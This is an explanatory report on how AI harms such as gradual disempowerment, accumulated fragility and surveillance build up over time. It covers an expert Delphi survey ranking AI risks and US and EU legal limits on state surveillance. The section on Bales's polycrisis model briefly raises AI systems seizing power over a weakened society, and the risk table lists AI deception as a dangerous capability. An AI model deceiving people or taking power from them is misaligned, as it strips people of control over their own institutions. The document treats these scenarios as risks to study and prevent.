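People usually resist a harm, which reduces g. If each round would make the next 1.1 times as large and resistance subtracts 0.3 from that factor, then g is 0.8 and the total is 5d. Without resistance, the harm would grow until it saturated. The total is very sensitive to the strength of resistance. If resistance halves to 0.15, g rises to 0.95 and the total to 20d. If it falls to 0.1 or less, the total has no limit.

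Delay also raises the total. If people push back only after five rounds of growth at 1.1, the total is about 14d instead of 5d, even though they resist just as strongly once they start.

These numbers are illustrative. A real g would change from round to round and be hard to measure. Some loops are also self-limiting. In China, unrest prompts police to buy face recognition, which may then reduce the unrest and, with it, further purchases.

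### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people, because companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. AI would remove much of that need, and people would then find these systems harder to steer. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals, and states put the same pressure on one another.

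Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In the earlier stage, people would still hold many jobs, but anyone who let AI make their judgements for them would already have given up some influence.

One part of society might be able to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because people who live on state payments no longer fund the state, and the state gains leverage over them. The strength of this argument depends on how the payments work, since a government could cut a discretionary benefit more easily than it could take away shares that citizens own.

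Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people have less and less say, even though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Serious harm becomes catastrophe when people can no longer regain their influence, even if they still live comfortably and no disaster has happened.

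The argument is weakest at this last step, because a loss of influence may be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) discusses a related outcome, in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely but very severe "tail risk", and also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

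### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because of surveillance. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

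In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a terrible month. It becomes a catastrophe because the society is too fragile to absorb the shock. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and notes that Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Interconnection also allows countries that escape the worst to help the others.

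### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into three claims. AI causes several distinct harms; these interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone; and the result causes or amounts to a catastrophe. He starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and AI agents do not have unlimited ambitions. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's capacity to respond:

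- Unrest: inequality leaves many people seeking elite status that they cannot get. Some of them lead movements against the existing elite, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Exhaustion: repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Insulated elites: people with private hospitals and gated homes notice less of the damage and have less reason to repair it.
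- Confusion: disinformation and rapid change make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

In the feedback model, harms that interact in this way could do more damage than they would separately. Two harms that each do 5d of damage total 10d if they don't interact. If together they halve society's pushback against both, each does 20d of damage, for a total of 40d.

Bales then describes three ways a weakened society could reach catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme power and keep it. Competing organisations could hand so many decisions to AI that no human controls the overall direction. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if they already ran much of society and people could not organise against them. He calls all three speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve study.

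| Account | What builds up | What turns serious harm into catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions need people less and less | People permanently lose the means to regain influence |
| Kasirzadeh | Society becomes more fragile | A triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse |
| Bales | Harms weaken society's capacity to respond | Extreme power or loss of human control persists, or AI takes over |

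If AI made a country richer, safer and calmer while its citizens lost influence over how it was run, the country would be moving towards the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But by Kasirzadeh's standard, its risk of collapse might be falling.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only the feedback that makes harms worse (the push of 1.1 in the model) and leave out the pushback. He expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to organise, while those whose incomes depend on AI defend it. The conflict could slow AI, redirect it or lead countries to adopt different policies, which would make a uniform global decline less likely.

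People might also act before the losses arrive. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI's development.

Jedlička's criticism is partly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for local recoveries, and her scenario includes protests and riots, though these only deepen the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people would not notice what was happening and stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation. But neither account estimates how strong resistance would be. Bales, whom Jedlička does not examine in detail, acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident could prompt regulation that also reduces other harms, but sets such effects aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. All three accounts are therefore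 better evidence that such a catastrophe is possible than that it is likely.

Past revolts against machines had different results. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, troops put down the movement, and the industry continued to mechanise. Farm labourers began destroying threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. The government hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia, but the historians Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. A suppressed movement can therefore still slow a technology, probably more easily when employers gain little from it.

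Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they won a contract after a 148-day strike that barred studios from requiring them to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce their credit. The contract did not stop studios from developing AI, and it covered only one well-organised profession. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

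The best reply to Jedlička is that AI may weaken people's ability to resist. The writers won because the studios still needed their scripts. A studio with software that wrote equally good scripts could have waited until the strikers ran out of money. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or its soldiers' consent could wait out its opponents in the same way. Jedlička concedes much of this. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they often have before.

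Resistance in one country may also fail because of competition from others. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that writing, printing, industrialisation and the internet all caused disruption but became governable as new norms and institutions emerged. This history offers some reassurance, but in each case societies still needed most people's work and cooperation. Nobody has observed a society that can do without them, so history cannot show whether its people would keep their influence or lose it for good.

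Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. But at that stage most people have lost little, so they have less reason to take risks. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike suggests that people sometimes resist early anyway, because the writers demanded limits on AI before it could replace them.

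## How the harms are measured and ranked

To act early against a slow harm, people have to judge how bad it is and whether it is growing. Researchers can record what is already happening, or they can ask experts what they expect, as in the largest attempt to rank AI risks.

### How the Delphi study worked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in several rounds, using the Delphi method. Each expert answers alone, then reads the other experts' anonymous ratings and reasons, and can revise the first answer. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

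The experts rated 24 types of risk from the AI Risk Repository, a public database at MIT. It contains 1,725 risks collected from 74 earlier lists and sorted by cause and subject. The repository records what people have warned about, so a type of risk with many entries is not necessarily likely or serious.

Experts considered the years 2025 to 2030 in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further steps against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined different policies.

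For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by those points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, so the score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

Separately, all 272 experts chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most.

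### What the experts expected

These five risks had the highest severity scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (races between companies or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
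| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Power centralisation" covers both power concentration and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Its 18% has a 95% interval of 12% to 25%, which shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The interval does not account for whether such experts as a group are too worried or not worried enough. When the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

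The experts expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, which technical safeguards do little to change.

Surveillance is split between two categories, "loss of privacy" and "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale". The second ranked in the top three for 22.1% of experts. The loss of a shared reality did so for 21.6%, the same share as dangerous capabilities.

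Loss of privacy, loss of human agency, overreliance on AI and loss of a shared reality all scored lower on severity than the five risks in the table. The experts still gave each a 5–10% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations in place.

Overreliance ranked 8th among the experts' concerns but only 20th in severity. Part of the gap may arise because all the experts could name overreliance as a concern, but only those with expertise in it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may care about things that the severity scale does not fully capture.

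### How the scale shapes the ranking

The scale covers ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and damage to rights, democracy and privacy. It has no category for skills, judgement or relationships, so experts had to rate those losses by the other harms they might cause. One expert on overreliance pointed to the cost of court cases in which lawyers had filed briefs invented by AI. Another judged the loss of human agency partly by how many people might kill themselves after depending on chatbots for emotional support. If people lost many of their friends or forgot how to do their jobs, the harm could still be rated "negligible" unless it also led to deaths, financial loss or damage to rights.

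The top two levels show what experts had to treat as equal:

| Kind of harm | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Democracy | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or entrenched authoritarian rule |
| Privacy | Widespread surveillance | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

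Saeri and colleagues doubt that these harms are equally bad, and suggest that entrenched authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths. That change could reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people and another a 2% chance of causing entrenched authoritarian rule. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the first risk is five times worse. If authoritarian rule is as bad as 100 million deaths, the second risk is 20 times worse, because 2% of 100 million is 2 million and 10% of 1 million is 100,000.

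MIT FutureTech told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it passes any one of the thresholds, and the financial one is often the easiest to pass. That threshold, $100 billion, is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

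Experts could also have very different events in mind, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent dictatorship. In their comments on power centralisation, one expert discussed large companies forcing AI start-ups out of business, while another worried about a few companies selling personal data to a government for surveillance.

Averaging the levels creates another problem, because each step up the scale represents a much larger loss than the one before. Suppose one risk is certain to cost $10 million (level 3), while another is equally likely to cost nothing (level 1) or $100 billion (level 5). Both average 3, but the expected loss is $10 million for the first and $50 billion for the second. For rare disasters, the chance of catastrophe is more informative than the average severity score.

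### Why the percentages are beliefs

The 18% is an average of what people believe, because nobody can count past cases in which advanced AI entrenched a dictatorship the way an insurer counts past house fires to estimate risk. The outcome in 2030 will barely test the estimate, since an 18% chance is compatible with either a catastrophe or its absence.

The experts may be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, in one case as about 800 million deaths, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap between these estimates and the experts' is due to pessimism.

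The panel was also unrepresentative. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America, while two were from Africa and three from Latin America. This imbalance matters for harms, such as surveillance, that depend heavily on the kind of government people live under.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. These figures can't simply be added together, because the combined chance depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all depended on the same underlying event, it could be as low as about 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The researchers did not ask for a combined estimate. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes one of them, Peter Slattery,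 as saying, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

### Why five years is too short for slow harms

The researchers chose a five-year period because experts could base their answers on current trends, while 10 or 15 years would have required much more guesswork. Five years is sensible for cyberattacks, but it can misrank harms that develop slowly.

Recall the harsh policy, with yearly damage h = 2 and a yearly chance of ending r = 20%, and the mild one, with h = 0.5 and r = 1%. The expected damage over the first five years is

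h × (1 − (1 − r)⁵)/r,

which gives 6.7 units for the harsh policy and 2.5 for the mild one. The harsh policy looks almost three times as bad, although the mild one does far more damage in the long run.

A survey that looked further ahead would not solve this by itself, because experts have little basis for predicting the 2050s. It might help to ask them about the next five years and, separately, how hard the resulting situation would be to undo. One expert in the study expected people to neglect the loss of human agency until 2030, even though the years before then might offer the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes.

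### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. The typical vulnerability rating for AI users and members of the public affected by AI was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing capacity or data usually received a vulnerability rating of 2. Experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors of the economy.

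Experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and organisations that set standards. Both usually received a 4 or 5, while the affected public received a 2 or 3. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that this split is normal in dangerous industries. For example, airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash, but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Mandatory standards and liability laws push them to do so, while similar rules for AI are new or missing.

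One expert who disagreed with the majority compared developers to knife makers, who cannot prevent stabbings without making their knives useless. Another argued that regulators are responsible for making others act, much as judges punish crimes without being responsible for them. Saeri and colleagues note that better evidence could settle many disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely moral.

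A single rating also combines whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it helps to cause the harm. These can conflict when power is concentrating. For example, a government may have both the duty and the means to stop the concentration, but also be the one gaining power.

### Incident databases

Researchers can also track harms that have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

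That rise could mean that AI was doing more harm, that more people were using it, or that journalists were reporting on it more often. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many people used each system and how many incidents nobody reported.

Incidents vary enormously in size. A single fake video can count as one incident, and so can the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The scandal went on for years before it became national news, and a slow loss of skills may never produce an event that anyone could report.

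### Indices of democracy and internet freedom

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate their countries on matters such as fair elections and press freedom. A statistical model adjusts for experts who rate more strictly than others. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

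Such ratings can capture a gradual decline that no single event reveals, but experts' standards may change. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) examined more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that modern leaders often weaken democracy in ways that such counts miss, such as by pressuring judges while still holding elections.

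Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, scores internet freedom from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* found a 15th consecutive year of global decline, with conditions worsening in 28 of 72 countries and improving in 17. Scores near the bottom of the scale can barely reflect large changes. China scored 10 in 2019 and 9 in 2025, so even a large expansion of AI surveillance there could hardly lower its score.

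Neither index shows how much of a decline AI caused. A country may lose points because its leader jailed journalists, which might not have required any software. The market concentration index and the Carnegie Endowment's surveillance index record who holds a market or owns a technology, but not whether anyone is harmed.

### Surveys and usage logs

Surveys can cover feelings and relationships that official records don't contain. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would make them better. These answers show what people expect, which may differ from what is happening to their friendships.

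People are also poor at reporting their own behaviour. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) found a correlation of only about 0.4 between how much people said they used digital media and their logged use. A survey that links heavy chatbot use to loneliness could therefore be misleading if lonely people overestimate their use more than others do.

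AI companies have exact records of how people use their products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so roughly 340 million messages a week concerned these topics.

Logs record what people type but rarely what happens to them afterwards. Anthropic, for example, studied conversations with Claude but could not determine why worrying ones had become more common. Companies also choose which results to publish, and each can see only its own users. An independent researcher with permission to link logs to later interviews could learn much more, but collecting such intimate data would create its own privacy risk.

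### How much of a harm AI caused

One expert in the Delphi study called false information a catastrophic risk partly because scams cost Australia about $10 billion a year and many scammers use AI. Some of those scams would have happened without AI, and nobody can directly observe how much harm AI added.

Another expert asked whether the ratings should measure total harm or this difference, and gave a medical example. A formula that estimates kidney function can make some patients seem healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants and may die waiting. A blood test might be more accurate, but some of the same patients might not be able to afford it. The formula's harm depends on whether the alternative is the test or no diagnosis.

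Even with a clear alternative, AI's share can be hard to define when causes interact. Suppose a government has a law against criticising its leader and an AI system that reads everyone's posts:

| Law | AI system | Arrests of critics per year |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 |

Suppose that removing an AI system would prevent 80 of 100 arrests, and repealing the law behind them would prevent 90. At least 70 of the arrests then depend on both, so it would be wrong to attribute 80% to the AI and the other 20% to the law. A useful estimate therefore states how much harm a specific change would prevent, such as switching off the AI while keeping the law.

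### A set of indicators for one harm

A good set of indicators would record four things about a harm: its current level, its trend, how much of it is due to AI and how easily people could reverse it. For example, doctors who use AI might become worse at finding growths without it. A health service could track the level and trend of their skill by regularly testing them with the AI switched off. It could introduce AI in only half its clinics and compare the two groups to estimate how much of any decline is due to AI. After two years, the clinics using AI could give it up for three months to test how easily the doctors regain their skill.

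| Growths found in examinations without AI | At the start | After two years | After three more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics that introduced AI | 28% | 23% | 26% |
| Clinics that did not | 28% | 27% | 27% |

- Level: doctors who normally use AI find growths in 23% of examinations without it.
- Trend: their rate has fallen by 5 percentage points, or 2.5 a year.
- Share due to AI: the rate also fell by 1 point in the other clinics, perhaps because patients changed. That leaves 4 of the 5 points for AI.
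- Ease of reversal: after three months without AI, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 4 points to 1, so doctors have recovered three quarters of the loss.

The third figure is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The health service could make this more likely by choosing at random which clinics get AI first. It would also need many examinations. With 1,000 in each group at each date, the margin of error on the 4 points would be about 5.5 points, so the whole effect could be due to chance. With 5,000, it would be about 2.4 points. The true margins would be wider, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

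Experienced doctors might quickly regain the skill of working unaided, but trainees who had never worked without AI would not have learned it in the first place. The health service should therefore report results for the two groups separately and count how many doctors could still teach the unaided method.

Filling in all four indicators for a whole country is much harder. For government surveillance, V-Dem's experts rate how closely governments monitor political content on social media, which gives a level and a trend. Estimating AI's share requires comparing agencies that adopted it at different times, such as Chinese police forces that bought face recognition in different years. Ease of reversal might be the simplest to test, by ordering an agency to delete a set of records and having an outsider check whether it did. The outsider would need to look for stray copies, such as ICE's copies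 of the Medicaid file.

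## Who can limit AI surveillance by states

An order to delete surveillance records works only if somebody has the legal power to give it and can check that the agency obeyed. Six kinds of body can refuse a state something it needs for surveillance, such as a warrant, money, data or software:

| Body | Legal power | Information it can compel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Refuse a warrant, exclude evidence or order an agency to stop | Evidence from both sides of a case | Somebody must bring a case, and few people learn that an agency has watched them |
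| Legislatures | Ban a practice, let a power expire or withhold money | Testimony and documents | A majority may favour the surveillance, and few members see secret files |
| Data protection authorities | Order deletion and, in some countries, fine the police | Records of how an agency uses personal data | National security exemptions; the United States has no national authority of this kind |
| Intelligence oversight bodies | Inspect agencies and, in some countries, veto warrants | Secret files and search logs | They can publish little, and a government may be able to dismiss their members |
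| Local governments | Cancel contracts and set rules for local police | Contracts and local search logs | Their authority ends at the city boundary |
| Suppliers | Refuse a sale or restrict use in the contract | Only what the contract obliges the customer to tell them | The state can buy from somebody else |

### When US police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, which a judge should grant only if they show probable cause and specify what they are looking for. A search occurs when police physically intrude on someone's property or violate their "reasonable expectation of privacy". For decades, courts held that people give up that expectation when they voluntarily share information with a company such as a bank. This "third-party doctrine" would leave most modern data unprotected, because phone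 users share so much with companies.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) by treating police access to days or months of phone-mast records as a search. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) recounts how police investigating a robbery in Virginia used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of the building. They obtained three names and about two hours of one man's location data. The justices ruled by six votes to three that even this was a search.

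The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Alito, who dissented, pointed out that the ruling would not help Chatrie himself, because courts admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. Google has also stopped keeping location histories on its own servers. But many other apps still collect such data, and police will now normally need a warrant to demand it.

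Courts can limit mass surveillance by requiring requests for data to be specific, and cheaper analysis does not remove that requirement. Techdirt reports, for example, that federal judges in Mississippi have rejected FBI requests for "tower dumps", which cover every phone that connected to a mast, because such requests cannot be specific enough.

### Why bought data can escape the rule

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned records that police had demanded. Data brokers sell similar records willingly, so agencies can argue that buying them is not a search. A 1986 law bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it covers few of the apps and brokers that trade in location data. McKenna (2023), in *Why US agencies buy personal info and what it means*, writes that the law largely does not address such purchases.

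The FBI told the Senate in 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, reported from an internal document that US border officials have tracked phones with data from the online advertising industry. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans. Because these models can read data at low cost, analysts' time no longer limits what an agency can do with the data it buys.

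According to *Flock off*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, privacy groups think *Chatrie* could eventually restrict government purchases of location records too. If people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in these records, it is hard to see why a payment should remove it. The counterargument is that a sale involves no compulsion and that a private company could buy the same records. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many of them, but the Senate never voted on it.

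Regulators can also act against companies that sell personal data. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to back the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' location data.

Undisclosed government purchases of data are hard to regulate. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies acquire, with statistics on sensitive data and some of the spending. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls on Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

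### A surveillance law with an expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also pick up messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

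Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. In March, a secret court reportedly approved the programme for a year, and the law lets such approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, they will generally need an order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many current targets would probably not meet that test.

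Michigan Public (2026) reports that the government attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information from Section 702. Senior officials have warned Congress that delay could lead to deaths. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although they rose by about a third from 2024 to 2025. Civil society groups want a court order for each of these searches and an end to warrantless purchases of data from brokers. Even that reform would leave foreigners unprotected, because it covers only Americans' communications.

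Supporters hope to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because he expects "a very different 702" next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). On the other side, Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

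An expiry date makes a surveillance power easier to end, because supporters must win a vote each time to renew it, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. But the executive can look for another legal basis for the surveillance. Days before Section 702 lapsed, two senior senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Independent oversight has also weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews such programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

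### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Local police have built their own surveillance network through the company Flock Safety. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety’s License Plate Camera* cites an advocacy group's count of more than 5,000 US cities and towns where the company's cameras operate. The Institute for Justice, whose lawyers are challenging the 176 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, says that each camera photographs passing cars and reads their number plates. It says AI adds a "Vehicle Fingerprint", a description of the car's appearance, and the record goes into a database open to Flock customers across the country. Norfolk's police chief said it would be hard to drive any distance in the city without passing a camera.

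*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) refers to numerous reports of police misusing plate readers to stalk women. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who it said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff replied that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Whatever the motive, the office did not need a judge's approval to search for her nationwide.

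Flock Safety argues that anyone can see a car on a public road, and that its alerts report when a camera detects a listed plate but do not track the car continuously. Police and other supporters cite crimes that plate readers have helped solve and studies suggesting that the readers reduce car theft. The studies are better evidence, because police might have solved some of those crimes without the readers.

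Two federal judges recently reached opposite conclusions about warrantless searches of Flock's database. In Oklahoma, Judge Sara Hill threw out evidence in a drug case on 1 October 2026. A deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and got a month of data showing more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*. Her decision does not bind other courts and, according to *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026), it broke with a consistent pattern of rulings for the police. Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

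In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to exclude Flock evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis reasoned that each camera gives only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road. He found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and declined to speculate about what Flock might do in future.

The amount of data doesn't clearly distinguish these cases from *Chatrie*. Google could record a phone's position every two minutes, or about 60 times in two hours. The Oklahoma search returned a similar number of sightings, though over a month and only on roads. If Flock had ten times as many cameras on the same routes, 50 sightings a month might become 500, or about 17 a day, and they would start to show a car's movements from place to place. A court that looks only at today's system may therefore approve a method that becomes far more revealing as the network grows.

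Cities can limit surveillance without waiting for the courts. Tokson reports that more than 80 have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for license plate readers. In California, Santa Cruz and Mountain View stopped using Flock's readers early in 2026. El Cerrito's council voted 3–2 in May not to renew a contract, which the ACLU estimates will save $315,000 over three years.

But 80 is less than 2% of the places where Flock operates, and residents of a city that leaves still pass cameras in the next town. Leaving can also be difficult. Reason reports that when Elgin Community College in Illinois tried to cancel, Flock refused. The college tied rubbish bags over the cameras, and Flock's technicians cut the bags off.

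### What EU law bans

The EU has instead banned certain uses of AI in advance. Three prohibitions in its AI Act, all in force since February 2025, matter most for surveillance:

- Live identification: police may not use face recognition or other biometric systems to identify people from a distance in public places in real time.
- Crime prediction: nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or from personality traits.
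- Face databases: nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

The ban on live identification has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law that permits such uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

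The Act's wording leaves other gaps. Police may run face recognition on recorded footage, which the Act treats as "high-risk" rather than forbidden. The word "solely" allows software that helps officers assess a suspect based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them. The Act also does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so intelligence services may be able to use systems that police may not.

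The rules for high-risk systems normally require police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the rules for this kind of system, but not the bans, until December 2027.

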